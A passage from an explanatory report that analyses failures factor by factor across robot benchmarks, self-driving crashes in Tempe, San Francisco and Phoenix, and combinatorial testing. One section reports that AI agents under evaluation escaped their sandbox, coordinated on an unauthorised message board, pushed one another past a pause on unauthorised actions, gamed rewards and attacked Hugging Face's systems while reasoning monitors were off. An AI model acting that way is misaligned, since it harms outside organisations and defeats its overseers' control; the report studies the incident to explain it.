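### A robot under two disturbances

Robots are a harder test because they have to complete a task over many steps. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce the movements of a robot arm. The study used simulated tasks, such as putting a can of soup in a basket.

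Fei and colleagues first tested the models with one disturbance at a time. OpenVLA-OFT, one of the better models, completed 97.1 per cent of tasks under normal conditions. This fell to 59.7 per cent when they moved the camera and 37.2 per cent when they changed the arm's starting position. Another model, UniVLA, fell from 95.2 to 4.3 per cent when they moved the camera. They call the disturbances modest, which is debatable, since some put the camera at twice its usual distance.

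They then applied six disturbances to OpenVLA-OFT, singly and in all 15 pairs, with 2,000 trials each. The success rate for every pair was lower than the product of the two separate success rates, and by their test the interaction was statistically significant for 12 of the 15 pairs. The table shows four of the pairs. The values in its fourth column are not from the paper and were calculated using the rule for failures that never overlap.

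| Pair | Success with each alone (%) | Product (%) | Lowest possible without interaction (%) | Measured (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background and camera | 85.8 and 57.3 | 49.1 | 43.1 | 37.7 |
| Background and sensor noise | 85.8 and 71.5 | 61.3 | 57.3 | 51.1 |
| Object layout and light | 71.8 and 82.1 | 58.9 | 53.9 | 57.2 |
| Camera and starting position | 57.3 and 39.1 | 22.4 | 0 | 19.1 |

The results for background and camera are hard to explain without an interaction. If the two disturbances had acted separately, the robot should have succeeded about 43 per cent of the time, even if they never spoiled the same trial. Its actual success rate was five points lower, which is too large a gap to be chance. About one trial in 20 or more therefore failed only because both disturbances were present. This assumes that the single and paired trials used the same mixture of tasks and severities.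 Background and sensor noise show a similar gap. Separate effects alone could explain the failures for the other two pairs in the table.

Adding a second disturbance always cut success by at least nine points below the level under the harder one alone, whereas for Jeon and colleagues the hardest disturbance dominated. The most likely reason for the difference is that the robots here still succeeded some of the time under the harder disturbance, so a second one could lower their success further.

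### How much needs a combination

The robot failed in 62 per cent of trials when the background and camera position were both new, 43 per cent when only the camera position was new, and 14 per cent when only the background was new. The simpler explanation, that each change causes failures separately, could therefore account for as much as 57 of the 62 percentage points. An engineer with this robot should fix its response to a moved camera before working on combinations of changes.

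These experiments also combine values that are themselves new, so they measure what happens when two unfamiliar conditions coincide. Rain at night is a different case if the training data has many night scenes and many rainy scenes but none with both. Uselis and colleagues tested this kind of case directly, and their networks failed badly even though each value was familiar. The evidence on unseen combinations of familiar values therefore comes mostly from small, artificial images.

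Newer robots still struggle when a single factor takes a new value. *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports results on the same benchmark, again with one disturbance at a time. Its method raised success with a moved camera from 80.2 to 88.4 per cent, but gained only 0.3 points with a changed starting position, where the best of seven earlier models reached 50.2 per cent. Some factors thus seem consistently harder than others. Xie, Lee and colleagues had also found this in *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation* (2023). They ranked factors by difficulty in a simulated benchmark with 19 tasks and 11 factors, and the order was consistent with their tests on a real robot.

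Adding missing conditions to the training data improves performance under those conditions. Fei and colleagues retrained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs with varied conditions, and its success rate with a moved camera rose from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent. The new data did not vary the starting position, and the success rate when that was changed reached only 30.3 per cent. The camera result may be somewhat inflated, since the training angles were only five degrees from the test angles.

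Misleading correlations are hard to separate from unseen combinations because both can come from the same gap in the training data. If nearly every heart in the data is blue, red hearts are almost missing, and a network can learn from this that blue means heart. Adding red hearts may fix both problems. But a network may also learn the right rule from incomplete data, so a missing combination does not guarantee a failure.

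Fei and colleagues found that rewording the instructions did little harm to OpenVLA-OFT's performance. When they removed the instructions altogether, it did about as well as before on one group of tasks. When they told models to pick up a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the robot usually went for the original object. It had apparently learned which action went with each scene. A tester who varied only the wording would have rated it as robust and might have concluded that it understood language well.

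Learned components also fail in familiar conditions, which is easy to overlook. The original OpenVLA failed 23.5 per cent of the tasks with no disturbance. Even a good model can make most of its errors in ordinary conditions, because it mostly operates in them. As a hypothetical example, suppose night rain makes up 0.5 per cent of driving, and a pedestrian detector errs on half of its images of night rain and 1 per cent of its familiar images. Familiar conditions would still produce about four-fifths of its errors. None of the experiments measured how often its conditions occur in use, so their results do not show what share of real failures comes from combinations.

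### From one image to a moving system

A detector's accuracy on separate images is a poor guide to how a car will behave. If a detector misses a pedestrian in 30 per cent of images, and each miss is independent, it will miss the pedestrian in ten consecutive images about six times in a million. But misses are unlikely to be independent, because rain, darkness and the colour of the pedestrian's coat stay the same from one image to the next. A detector with the same accuracy might detect seven pedestrians in ten every time and never detect the other three, and a car relying on it would be much more likely to hit someone.

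When one component fails, others may compensate or fail too. Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera on three robot models that also used a wrist camera. The models still completed between 43 and 67 per cent of tasks, but almost none when both cameras were blacked out. A car may also have radar, or software that detects unfamiliar input and slows the car down. An image classifier tested on its own has none of these safeguards, so its failures may overstate the danger to a complete vehicle.

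Errors can also compound when a system acts over time. A robot that slightly misjudges a cup's position may knock it over and then face a scene absent from its training data. The robot trials include such consequences because each is a complete attempt at a task, but Fei and colleagues recorded only whether the attempt succeeded. They did not vary when disturbances began or in what order. In a driving test designed this way, a road that turns wet just after dark and one that has been wet since the afternoon would both count as wet and dark, even if a car handled only one of them safely.

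## Failures of vehicles and software agents examined factor by factor

The robot trials recorded whether each attempt succeeded, but not the order in which things went wrong. Accident investigators record that order, sometimes to a hundredth of a second, and also examine what people and companies did beforehand. Their reports make it possible to ask the same questions about very different failures. What physical conditions were present, and how did the design respond to them? What did people and the organisation do, and in what order did events happen? Was anything missing from training or testing, and which single change would have prevented the harm?

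In *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison*, Appicharla (2026) reanalyses a crash in Tempe, Arizona, and warns that people who know how an accident ended tend to exaggerate what others should have foreseen. Appicharla adds that later analysts depend mainly on the official report, so they may miss whatever the investigators left out.

### A pedestrian pushing a bicycle

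At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman in Tempe who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The road was dry and the street lights were on. The car, a modified Volvo, had been driving itself for about 19 minutes, with an employee in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's own records:

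| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Nowhere, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
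| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but now partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's lane |

The sensors had detected her in good time, but whenever the software changed its classification of an object, it discarded the record of where that object had been. Without a direction of movement to work from, it either treated her as stationary or assumed that she would move as objects of the new class usually do. A bicycle in a traffic lane usually travels along the lane, but she was walking across it.

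The software never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to the lack of a crosswalk, because the design did not account for jaywalkers. But it also found that the software could sometimes predict a mid-block crossing from a person's movements, as long as it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian. Someone without a bicycle might therefore have fared better. If so, the failure came from the combination of a pushed bicycle and no crosswalk, although the NTSB reported no test of this. Darkness probably affected the car less than the operator, because radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) do not need daylight.

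The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and, as designed, delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently. After the delay, the software could increase braking only gradually, to at most 7 metres per second squared. If it could not avoid a crash within these limits, it would sound an alert and slow the car gently.

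A car doing 45 mph under those limits needs roughly 42 metres to stop, and this one had about 22 metres left. Police estimated that it could physically brake harder, at about 9 metres per second squared. If it had done so after a lag of 0.3 seconds, it would have hit her at roughly 19 mph instead of 39, or she might have had time to get clear. (These distances and speeds are rough calculations from the recorded data.)

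Two other safeguards might have prevented the collision. Volvo's emergency braking system could detect pedestrians, but it was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk with its system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to less than 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed ideal sensors. The other safeguard was the operator. While the car was moving, she spent 34 per cent of her time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She was looking there for five of the last six seconds before the collision.

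Uber relied almost entirely on the operator's attention to compensate for the pause before braking, the disabled Volvo brakes and the gaps in path prediction. Yet in autumn 2017 the company had cut each car's crew from two people to one. Managers seldom checked the recordings from inside the cars, even though the checks they made between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy. The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, the pedestrian's decision to cross there, and Arizona's weak supervision of testing.

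Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers while the cars were driving themselves. The company used motorised dummies to teach operators to look out for jaywalkers, but it had not designed the software to expect them. The software's requirements were therefore mistaken, and another 50,000 trips would not have corrected them unless somebody had changed the design in response. After the crash, Uber enabled the software to predict a mid-block crossing and to keep an object's history after reclassifying it. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

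Any one of three changes would probably have saved her: keeping the tracking history for path prediction, leaving Volvo's automatic braking on, or having an attentive operator. This fits Cook's theory, which implies that several such changes would exist. The second braking system and an attentive operator are the more valuable changes because either could also have caught errors that nobody had thought of, while keeping the tracking history corrects only this kind of error.

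### A collision that the car misread

The San Francisco crash of 2 October 2023 depended much more on the order of events. Cruise (2024), the driverless taxi company owned mostly by General Motors, filed two linked reports on the crash with a California regulator. The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote one on the company's conduct, and the engineering consultancy Exponent wrote the other on the technology.

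At about 9:29 p.m., a woman entered a crosswalk against the signal, crossed the lane of a driverless Cruise car and paused in the next lane. About 2.4 seconds after she left the Cruise car's lane, a human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car was traveling at 17.6 mph when the Nissan hit her. It then hit her too and stopped, but started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived her injuries.

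The car's lidar detected the woman, and its software correctly classified her as a pedestrian, 38.3 seconds before the car hit her. Exponent found no sign that the car was working in a degraded state. According to Carrier Management (2024), Exponent identified three serious errors after the impact: the car failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of it had hit her, and miscalculated its own position.

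Each error affected the decision to move. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* explains that the software mistook a frontal impact for a side collision. The car therefore pulled over, at up to 7.7 mph, instead of making an emergency stop. The software also failed to recognise that the car was already in the lane next to the kerb, where it had much less reason to move. One camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view the whole time. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track her.

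Pulling over after a collision is usually sensible, because a stationary car in traffic can cause another crash. Cruise had designed the response to vary with the type of object, the place of impact and the likely severity. According to the company's recall notice, published by NHTSA, the wrong response could follow a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. This description covers far more than the events of that night, since a person who trips in front of a car could be in the same position even if no other vehicle, such as the Nissan, were involved.

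Her low position may also have been a common cause of more than one of the errors. Exponent found that she had fallen out of the lidar's view, and an impact with a body near the ground may be harder to locate. The mistake about the lane was probably independent of her position.

The simplest way to prevent the dragging would have been a rule that the car must stay still after any possible contact with a person until someone has checked underneath. The car could follow this rule without knowing which side was hit. The rule would not have prevented the Nissan from hitting the pedestrian or the first impact from the Cruise car, so what would have prevented the harm depends on which harm is meant. Cruise did have remote staff who received collision reports. According to an employee's notes, one of them saw that the car "was already pulling over to the side". Quinn Emanuel could not interview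 either of the remote staff whose accounts appear in those notes.

The filing and the recall notice don't establish whether Cruise had ever tested the software with a person under the car. Its cars had driven over five million miles without a pedestrian injury, but at 95 per cent confidence that record is compatible with a rate as high as about one such injury every 1.7 million miles. NHTSA also opened an investigation into how carefully Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians, after two crash reports and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

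The reports contain plenty about the organisation, but nearly all of it concerns events after the injury, which could not have caused it. More than 100 employees knew by the next morning that the car had dragged the woman. Executives were preoccupied with press stories that wrongly blamed their car for the first collision. They played a video to regulators without mentioning the dragging, and poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October.

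Much less is known about what Cruise did before the crash. Koopman (2024) points out that both reports excluded safety engineering and operational safety practices. Quinn Emanuel's clients included General Motors as well as Cruise, and Smith (2024) observes that the firm wrote nothing about General Motors' internal discussions. The NTSB found organisational causes in Tempe because it investigated the organisation, so the absence of such causes from the Cruise record is not evidence that there were none. Exponent declined to name a single root cause, citing the complexity of the interactions between the car, the woman, the Nissan and the surroundings.

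### Two cars and the same towed truck

A much less serious pair of collisions shows more about how failures repeat. On 11 December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards. The pickup was angled across a traffic lane and a centre turn lane. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt, and neither Waymo car had passengers.

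Waymo said both collisions happened because the towed pickup and the tow truck kept facing different directions, which led its cars to wrongly predict how the pickup would move. The company changed the software within weeks and later recalled the earlier version. As in Tempe, the cars detected an object but misjudged its path.

One collision might have been a coincidence of timing and position. The second makes that less likely, since another car met the same condition from a different starting point and made the same mistake. Both cars ran identical software, as did both measuring units on Ariane 5, so one fault could cause the same mistake across the whole fleet.

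Whether this was a new value of one factor or an unseen combination of several depends on how engineers describe the data, as with the white trailer at Williston. They could treat the angle between a vehicle's body and its direction of travel as one factor, or treat "tow truck", "pickup facing backwards" and "load at an angle" as three. Waymo did not publish an inventory of its training data, so outsiders cannot tell whether it included a similar case. Either way, the software has to give enough weight to how an object is moving, even when that conflicts with the direction it faces.

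### Dark traffic lights across a city

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights over a large area, and Waymo cars stopped at intersections and in the road, adding to the congestion. This failure didn't require any car to misjudge another vehicle. The immediate harm was blocked traffic, which could delay fire engines and ambulances in an emergency.

Waymo said its cars were already designed to treat a dark traffic signal as an all-way stop, and had passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm what to do. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited too long for an answer.

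Suppose, using invented figures, that the staff can answer 100 requests from cars a minute and normally receive 20. If a power cut raises the number to 200, the backlog grows by 100 requests a minute. After half an hour, 3,000 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait another 30 minutes. In practice, a car whose request is waiting would not send many more. The backlog grows only when requests exceed 100 a minute, so a test at the normal rate would not reveal the problem.

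One car tested at one dark intersection would probably have passed. The new value was the number of cars requesting help at the same time, a fleet-wide condition that no test of a single vehicle includes. The power cut was a common cause because it created the difficulty for every car at once, which overwhelmed the safeguard they shared. Waymo explained that it had set cautious confirmation rules during an earlier stage of deployment and would adapt them to its current scale. The original requirement may have been quite reasonable for a small fleet. Letting cars proceed without confirmation during a known power cut would probably have prevented most of the delay, but it would also have removed a human check.

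### Agents that broke out of a test

The same questions apply to failures of software agents. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An *agent* here is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions on a computer. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security weaknesses, and the agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet and, in most cases, from one another. OpenAI gives its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

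Task difficulty was the closest thing to a physical condition here. None of OpenAI's models had ever correctly answered 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks. These unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the evaluation but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board during the incident. Most accident records lack a comparison of this kind. The roughly fourfold difference is good evidence that the unsolved tasks mattered, even if some agents also spent longer on them and so had more time to post.

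OpenAI traced other factors to training. During a training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly tried to obtain rewards in unintended ways (*reward hacking*), and training reinforced some of this behaviour. They also shared information more often through unauthorised channels, which OpenAI believes grew out of legitimate training in which agents worked together. Each tendency might have done little damage alone. An agent that cheats but cannot communicate can use only its own discoveries, whereas these agents could build on one another's work even when their tasks differed.

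The safeguards were weaker than usual because OpenAI wanted to measure what the models could do. It had tested the isolated environment, but the agents found and combined previously unknown flaws in it. The evaluations also lacked the instructions and controls that restrain the models in OpenAI's public products, and the company did not run its monitors of the models' written reasoning. The single decision to treat an internal evaluation as needing less protection than a product left gaps in several safeguards.

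#### Warnings and a restart

An agent first sent a message to other agents on 12 May. In late May, an internal team noticed unauthorised messages and internet access. On 4 July, heavy activity by the agents caused a shared internal service to fail. OpenAI's security staff opened an incident the next day and repaired the service, which also cleared the message board, but those in charge did not know about the messages or understand their importance. Evaluations resumed, and by 8 July agents had set up a new board. From 10 July they targeted Hugging Face. An OpenAI security alert led staff to discover the wider activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion.

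The order of events mattered here too. If the people who saw the messages in May had reached those who repaired the service in July, the company might have kept the evaluations closed. The repair fixed the failure that staff could see but restored the conditions that had caused it. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company missed or did not act on several warnings. Babcock & Wilcox also failed to pass on a warning before Three Mile Island, though it had far longer to do so.

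The agents also affected one another. In one exchange, an agent noted in its reasoning that an action against a real system was unauthorised, and paused. Another agent then posted an order to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent continued. Other agents read the board and refused to take part. Testing each agent alone could not have revealed this influence, just as testing one Waymo car could not have produced a queue.

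METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI systems, carried out a separate investigation. METR reported that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. It thought their main motive was to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, more than to steal answers. OpenAI names cheating by looking up solutions as a primary driver, but its account contains evidence for METR's reading. Most of the agents already had the answer, and many continued because they had inferred from public documents that the scorer also checked the method, which OpenAI's version did not do. In Leveson's terms, these agents were working from a wrong process model, so their further effort could not have raised their scores.

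#### What would have stopped it

OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the intrusion. It also reports that, in an evaluation it built afterwards, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold under the controls and instructions of its public products. Either measure might well have prevented the harm, but both estimates come from the company and from people who knew what to look for. Staff would also have had to act on the alert, and in May a team had already seen the behaviour without stopping it. A hundredfold reduction still leaves some risk when there are very many runs, especially if one agent can recruit others.

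The independent investigators could not settle the organisational question. OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period includes the attack but not the warnings of May and June or the decision to restart. As with Cruise, outsiders know most about the part of each failure that the company asked others to study.

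Anthropic, another AI developer, disclosed a comparable failure the same month. Its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations that went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Because two developers had such trouble within months, OpenAI's case is unlikely to have been a freak accident. The comparison is loose, however, because a model may not need a rare combination of flaws to reach real systems. If an evaluation's settings leave those systems within reach, an instruction to attack whatever the model finds may be enough.

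### Why famous cases cannot give proportions

All these failures became well known because they were serious, strange or embarrassing, and most have long reports because their causes were tangled. An ordinary failure with an obvious cause gets a line in a database. The NTSB found 37 other crashes and incidents in Uber's records, all involving test cars that were driving themselves between September 2016 and March 2018. Another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of them, 25 times from behind. The test car hit something in only two, once a bent post that stuck out into its lane and once a parked car after the operator had swerved. In the other two, a passer-by vandalised a stationary car. None of the 37 resembled the fatal crash in Tempe, so generalising from that crash would give a very misleading picture of what usually happened to these cars.

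Larger collections of crash reports avoid this kind of selection but introduce other kinds. Parashar and Fan (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, started with 2,295 crashes of automated vehicles in NHTSA's records. They removed 384 whose written descriptions had been redacted, then kept only crashes in which both parties were going straight or turning, because their simulator could easily reproduce those movements. That left 235 crashes, about a tenth of the original set.

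Of the 235 crashes, 214 happened at intersections, 20 on highways and one in a traffic circle. In 120, both parties were going straight. The 91 per cent share at intersections can't be generalised to all automated-vehicle crashes, because the researchers had excluded nine crashes in ten for reasons that may well be related to location. For example, they would have excluded a crash involving a car reversing in a car park. These exclusions don't undermine the researchers' purpose, which was to generate varied test scenarios.

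The records also do not show whether a crash came from a mistaken requirement or an unseen combination of factors. All nine pairings of straight, left-turning and right-turning movements occur among the 235 crashes, the rarest of them once, but a pairing describes only the scene. It does not show whether the software misclassified an object, whether the situation was absent from its training data, or whether the other driver ran into a car that was operating correctly.

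Even a random sample of six failures would give only a rough estimate of the share that involve an unseen combination. If none of the six did, the true share could still be as high as 39 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, because 0.61 to the sixth power is about 0.05. To estimate proportions reliably, researchers would have to draw failures at random from a complete register and have access to the developers' data and designs. At least two people would have to code each case independently. The researchers would also need data from uneventful trips for comparison.

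### Sorting the cases

The table sorts the cases by the kind of explanation the evidence supports. One case can have several entries, because a mistaken requirement may do no harm until a new value or a particular sequence exposes it. "Possible" means the explanation fits but depends on information the companies have not published, and "unknown" means the public accounts give no basis for a judgement.

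| Case | New value | Unseen combination | Event sequence | Mistaken requirement | Organisational fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe | No; jaywalkers were familiar | Possible: pushed bicycle, no crosswalk | Yes: repeated reclassification erased her path | Yes: no provision for jaywalkers | Yes: weak risk assessment and supervision |
| Cruise, San Francisco | Possible: person low on the ground | Possible: fallen person and misread impact | Yes: first collision, second collision, pull-over | Yes: car could move without ruling out a person underneath | Unknown before the crash; poor disclosure after it |
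| Waymo, Phoenix | Likely: angle of the towed truck | Possible, if the parts of the scene count separately | No clear role | Unknown | Unknown |
| Waymo, San Francisco | Yes: number of simultaneous requests | Possible: dark signals and a large fleet | Yes: requests arrived faster than answers | Yes: confirmation rules from an earlier stage | Possible: planning for a citywide power cut |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Possible: unusually persistent agents | Possible: unsolved tasks, shared messages and weak safeguards | Yes: warnings, repair, restart, intrusion | Yes: rewards for results with too little check on methods | Yes: warnings did not reach the right people |
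| Anthropic's evaluations | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Likely: misconfigured evaluations |

The column for unseen combinations has no firm "yes", partly because evidence is lacking. An investigator would need an inventory of the training or test data to establish that a combination was unseen, and none of the companies has published one. Event sequences and mistaken requirements are easier to establish because they leave traces in vehicle logs, design documents and messages. The difference between the columns may therefore reflect what investigators can see as much as what caused the failures.

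## Testing every small combination of conditions

In *combinatorial testing*, a tester lists the conditions that could matter and makes sure that every small combination of them appears in at least one test. The companies behind these failures have not published such lists. If the interaction rule holds, combinatorial tests should expose most failures.

### From a list of factors to a set of tests

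Suppose a tester is preparing simulated drives for a car like the one in the Tempe crash. The tester first lists the factors, such as what a person in the road is doing (walking, riding a bicycle or pushing one), where the person crosses, the light, the weather and the car's speed. The method cannot make up for a factor missing from this list. If nobody lists the place of crossing, everyone in the tests may use a crosswalk, so the car would never meet a person pushing a bicycle across the middle of a block.

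Next, the tester divides each factor into a few values. Speed has no natural divisions, so the tester might choose three ranges and try one speed from each. This assumes that the system behaves the same way throughout each range. In a conventional program, the tester can often set the boundaries where the program's rules change, but a neural network has no such visible boundaries. When Pei and colleagues slightly darkened an image, the steering network steered into a guardrail, but it might have passed a test at another brightness in the same range.

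The tester also removes combinations that cannot occur. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that runs on three operating systems, with three browsers, two kinds of network and two databases. On Linux, one of the browsers works with only one kind of network. This rules out two of the 36 combinations, and nine of the remaining 34 are enough to include every pair of values.

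Excluding some combinations makes it much harder to find the smallest set of tests. Serra, Guan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* that the problem is easy for pairs of yes-or-no factors but becomes NP-hard once some pairs are forbidden, meaning that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. Testers can accept a few more tests than necessary, but a wrong exclusion is more dangerous. Uber's software made no provision for jaywalkers, and a tester might likewise have excluded mid-block crossings because they should not happen.

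The tester then chooses t, the number of factors to combine. Kuhn and colleagues suggest studying the failures of similar systems and setting t one higher than the largest number of conditions any failure required. If that number were four, the tester would cover all five-way combinations.

Finally, a program generates a *covering array*, a set of tests in which every t-way combination appears at least once. Here is one for three yes-or-no factors and t = 2:

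| Test | Night | Rain | Oncoming headlights | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No | 000 |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | 011 |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | 101 |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | 110 |

For any two of the three factors, the table includes all four combinations of values (00, 01, 10 and 11). Four tests therefore cover all 12 pairs, while testing every possible case would take eight. But a car that fails only at night, in rain, with headlights shining at it would pass all four tests, because that case, 111, is not in the table. To be sure of finding this failure, the tester would have to set t to 3, which for three factors means running all eight cases.

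### Why twenty factors need thousands of tests, not trillions

The savings are much larger with more factors. A system with 20 factors of ten values each has 10^20 possible cases. At a billion tests a second, running them all would take over 3,000 years.

With k factors of v values each, the number of t-way combinations is C(k, t) × v^t, where C(k, t) is the number of ways to choose t factors from k. For 20 factors with 10 values each and t = 4, there are 4,845 ways to choose the factors and 10,000 ways to set each choice, which gives 48,450,000 four-way combinations. Each test sets all 20 factors, so it covers 4,845 of these combinations. If no combination appeared twice, 10,000 tests would cover them all. Some repetition is unavoidable, and Kuhn and colleagues estimated that roughly 20,000 tests would be enough. If each test were a simulated drive lasting one minute, one computer could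 finish in two weeks.

A calculation with random tests shows why the number of factors has so little effect. A random test has a chance of 1/v^t of containing any particular t-way combination. The chance that N random tests all miss it is (1 − 1/v^t)^N, or about e^(−N/v^t). The expected number of combinations still missing after N tests is therefore about:

C(k, t) × v^t × e^(−N/v^t)

Once this number is below one, at least one set of N tests must contain every combination, because if every set missed at least one, the average number missing would be at least one. That happens when N is larger than v^t × ln(C(k, t) × v^t). For a fixed t, C(k, t) grows roughly as k^t, whose logarithm is t times the logarithm of k. The number of tests therefore grows about as v^t times the logarithm of the number of factors.

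For the 20 factors, the formula gives about 177,000 tests, so a well-designed array avoids most of the tests that random testing would need. Doubling the list to 40 factors would raise the formula's result by only about 17 per cent, even though the number of possible cases would rise from 10^20 to 10^40. Doubling the number of values per factor would raise the result much more, because it multiplies v^t by 16 when t is 4. A tester can therefore include many factors but has to limit the number of values for each, which makes coarse ranges hard to avoid.

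Mathematicians know the exact minimum number of tests needed to cover every combination of values for each pair of yes-or-no factors. Serra and colleagues give the rule that N tests can cover up to C(N − 1, N/2) factors, with N/2 rounded up if N is odd. Four tests are enough for 3 factors, as in the table, six tests for 10 factors, ten tests for 126 and fourteen tests for 1,716.

### Finding the combination behind a failure

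A failed test does not show which of its conditions caused the failure. *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement* (Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, 2021) describes the usual way to find out. The tester lists every combination of conditions that occurs in a failing test, then crosses out those that also occur in a passing test, since a combination that always causes a failure cannot occur in a test that passes.

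Suppose that only test 4 in the table fails, with night, rain and no oncoming headlights. Night alone cannot be the cause, because the car passed test 3 at night. It passed test 2 in rain and test 1 without headlights, so neither of those is enough either. No passing test contains any of test 4's three pairs, so all three remain suspects. Three new tests can separate them:

| New test | Suspect pair that it contains |
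|---|---|
| Night, rain, headlights (111) | Night and rain |
| Night, dry, no headlights (100) | Night and no headlights |
| Day, rain, no headlights (010) | Rain and no headlights |

If the car fails only the test with night, rain and headlights, the combination of night and rain caused the failure in test 4. If it passes all three tests, that failure required all three conditions of test 4.

When a test includes more factors, many more combinations could have caused a failure. A single test of 20 factors contains 190 pairs and 4,845 four-way combinations, and the tester may need several rounds of new tests to narrow them down.

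Learned components also break the assumption that a harmful combination always causes a failure. A pedestrian detector may miss one person on a rainy night and find another a minute later, so one passed test doesn't show that the combination of rain and darkness is safe. For such systems, Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker treat a combination as suspect if it passes a threshold, such as being five times as common in failing tests as in passing ones. They warn that with too few tests for the number of possible combinations, some combinations will appear linked to failure by chance.

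### Measuring tests that already exist

Most engineers already have tests, or a dataset, and want to know what is missing. *Combinatorial coverage* is the share of all possible t-way combinations that a test set contains. Kuhn's earlier example, the four tests 0000, 0110, 1001 and 0111 of factors a, b, c and d, shows how to calculate it:

| Factors | Pairs present | Pairs missing | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
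| a and b | 00, 01, 10 | 11 | 0.75 |
| a and c | 00, 01, 10 | 11 | 0.75 |
| a and d | 00, 01, 11 | 10 | 0.75 |
| b and c | 00, 11 | 01, 10 | 0.50 |
| b and d | 00, 01, 10, 11 | None | 1.00 |
| c and d | 00, 01, 10, 11 | None | 1.00 |

The tests contain 19 of the 24 pairs, so the coverage is 19/24, or 0.79. The list of missing pairs is more useful than the coverage figure because the tester can use it to choose new tests. Adding two tests, 1100 and 1010, would cover all five missing pairs.

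Tests that engineers write by judgement often miss some combinations. Kuhn found that 7,489 tests of a NASA spacecraft's software, which had 82 variables, did not include every pair of variable values. Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker cite an analysis of tests for the train maker Bombardier Transportation, which found that the tests covered on average 78.6 per cent of pairs, 57 per cent of three-way combinations and 13 per cent of six-way combinations.

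There is good evidence that higher coverage helps testers find faults in conventional software. Qin and colleagues compared 295,624 sets of tests on eight open-source projects and found that a set's combinatorial coverage predicted how many faults it detected. A theorem on Kuhn's slides gives one reason. If the tests contain a share M of the combinations, each branch of the program runs for at least a share B of them, and M + B is greater than 1, then the tests must run every branch. This is because the missing combinations are too few to include all those that trigger any one branch.

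This argument does not carry over to neural networks, which run the same code for every image and differ from one another in their weights. NIST's project page *Combinatorial Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* argues that conventional code coverage cannot be applied to such systems and that testers should measure the range of inputs instead. Experiments are needed to determine whether that measurement predicts a network's errors.

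### Aircraft in the north and the south

Cody, Adams and colleagues (2020) asked a practical version of this question in *Artificial Intelligence Certification in Operational Environments*. They asked whether engineers can anticipate a loss of accuracy when a model that learned to recognise aircraft in satellite images of Southern California is used on images of Northern California.

Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) proposed a measure for comparing two datasets, which later papers call *set-difference coverage*. If S is the set of t-way combinations in the training data and T is the set in the new data, the measure is:

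(number of combinations in T but not in S) / (number of combinations in T)

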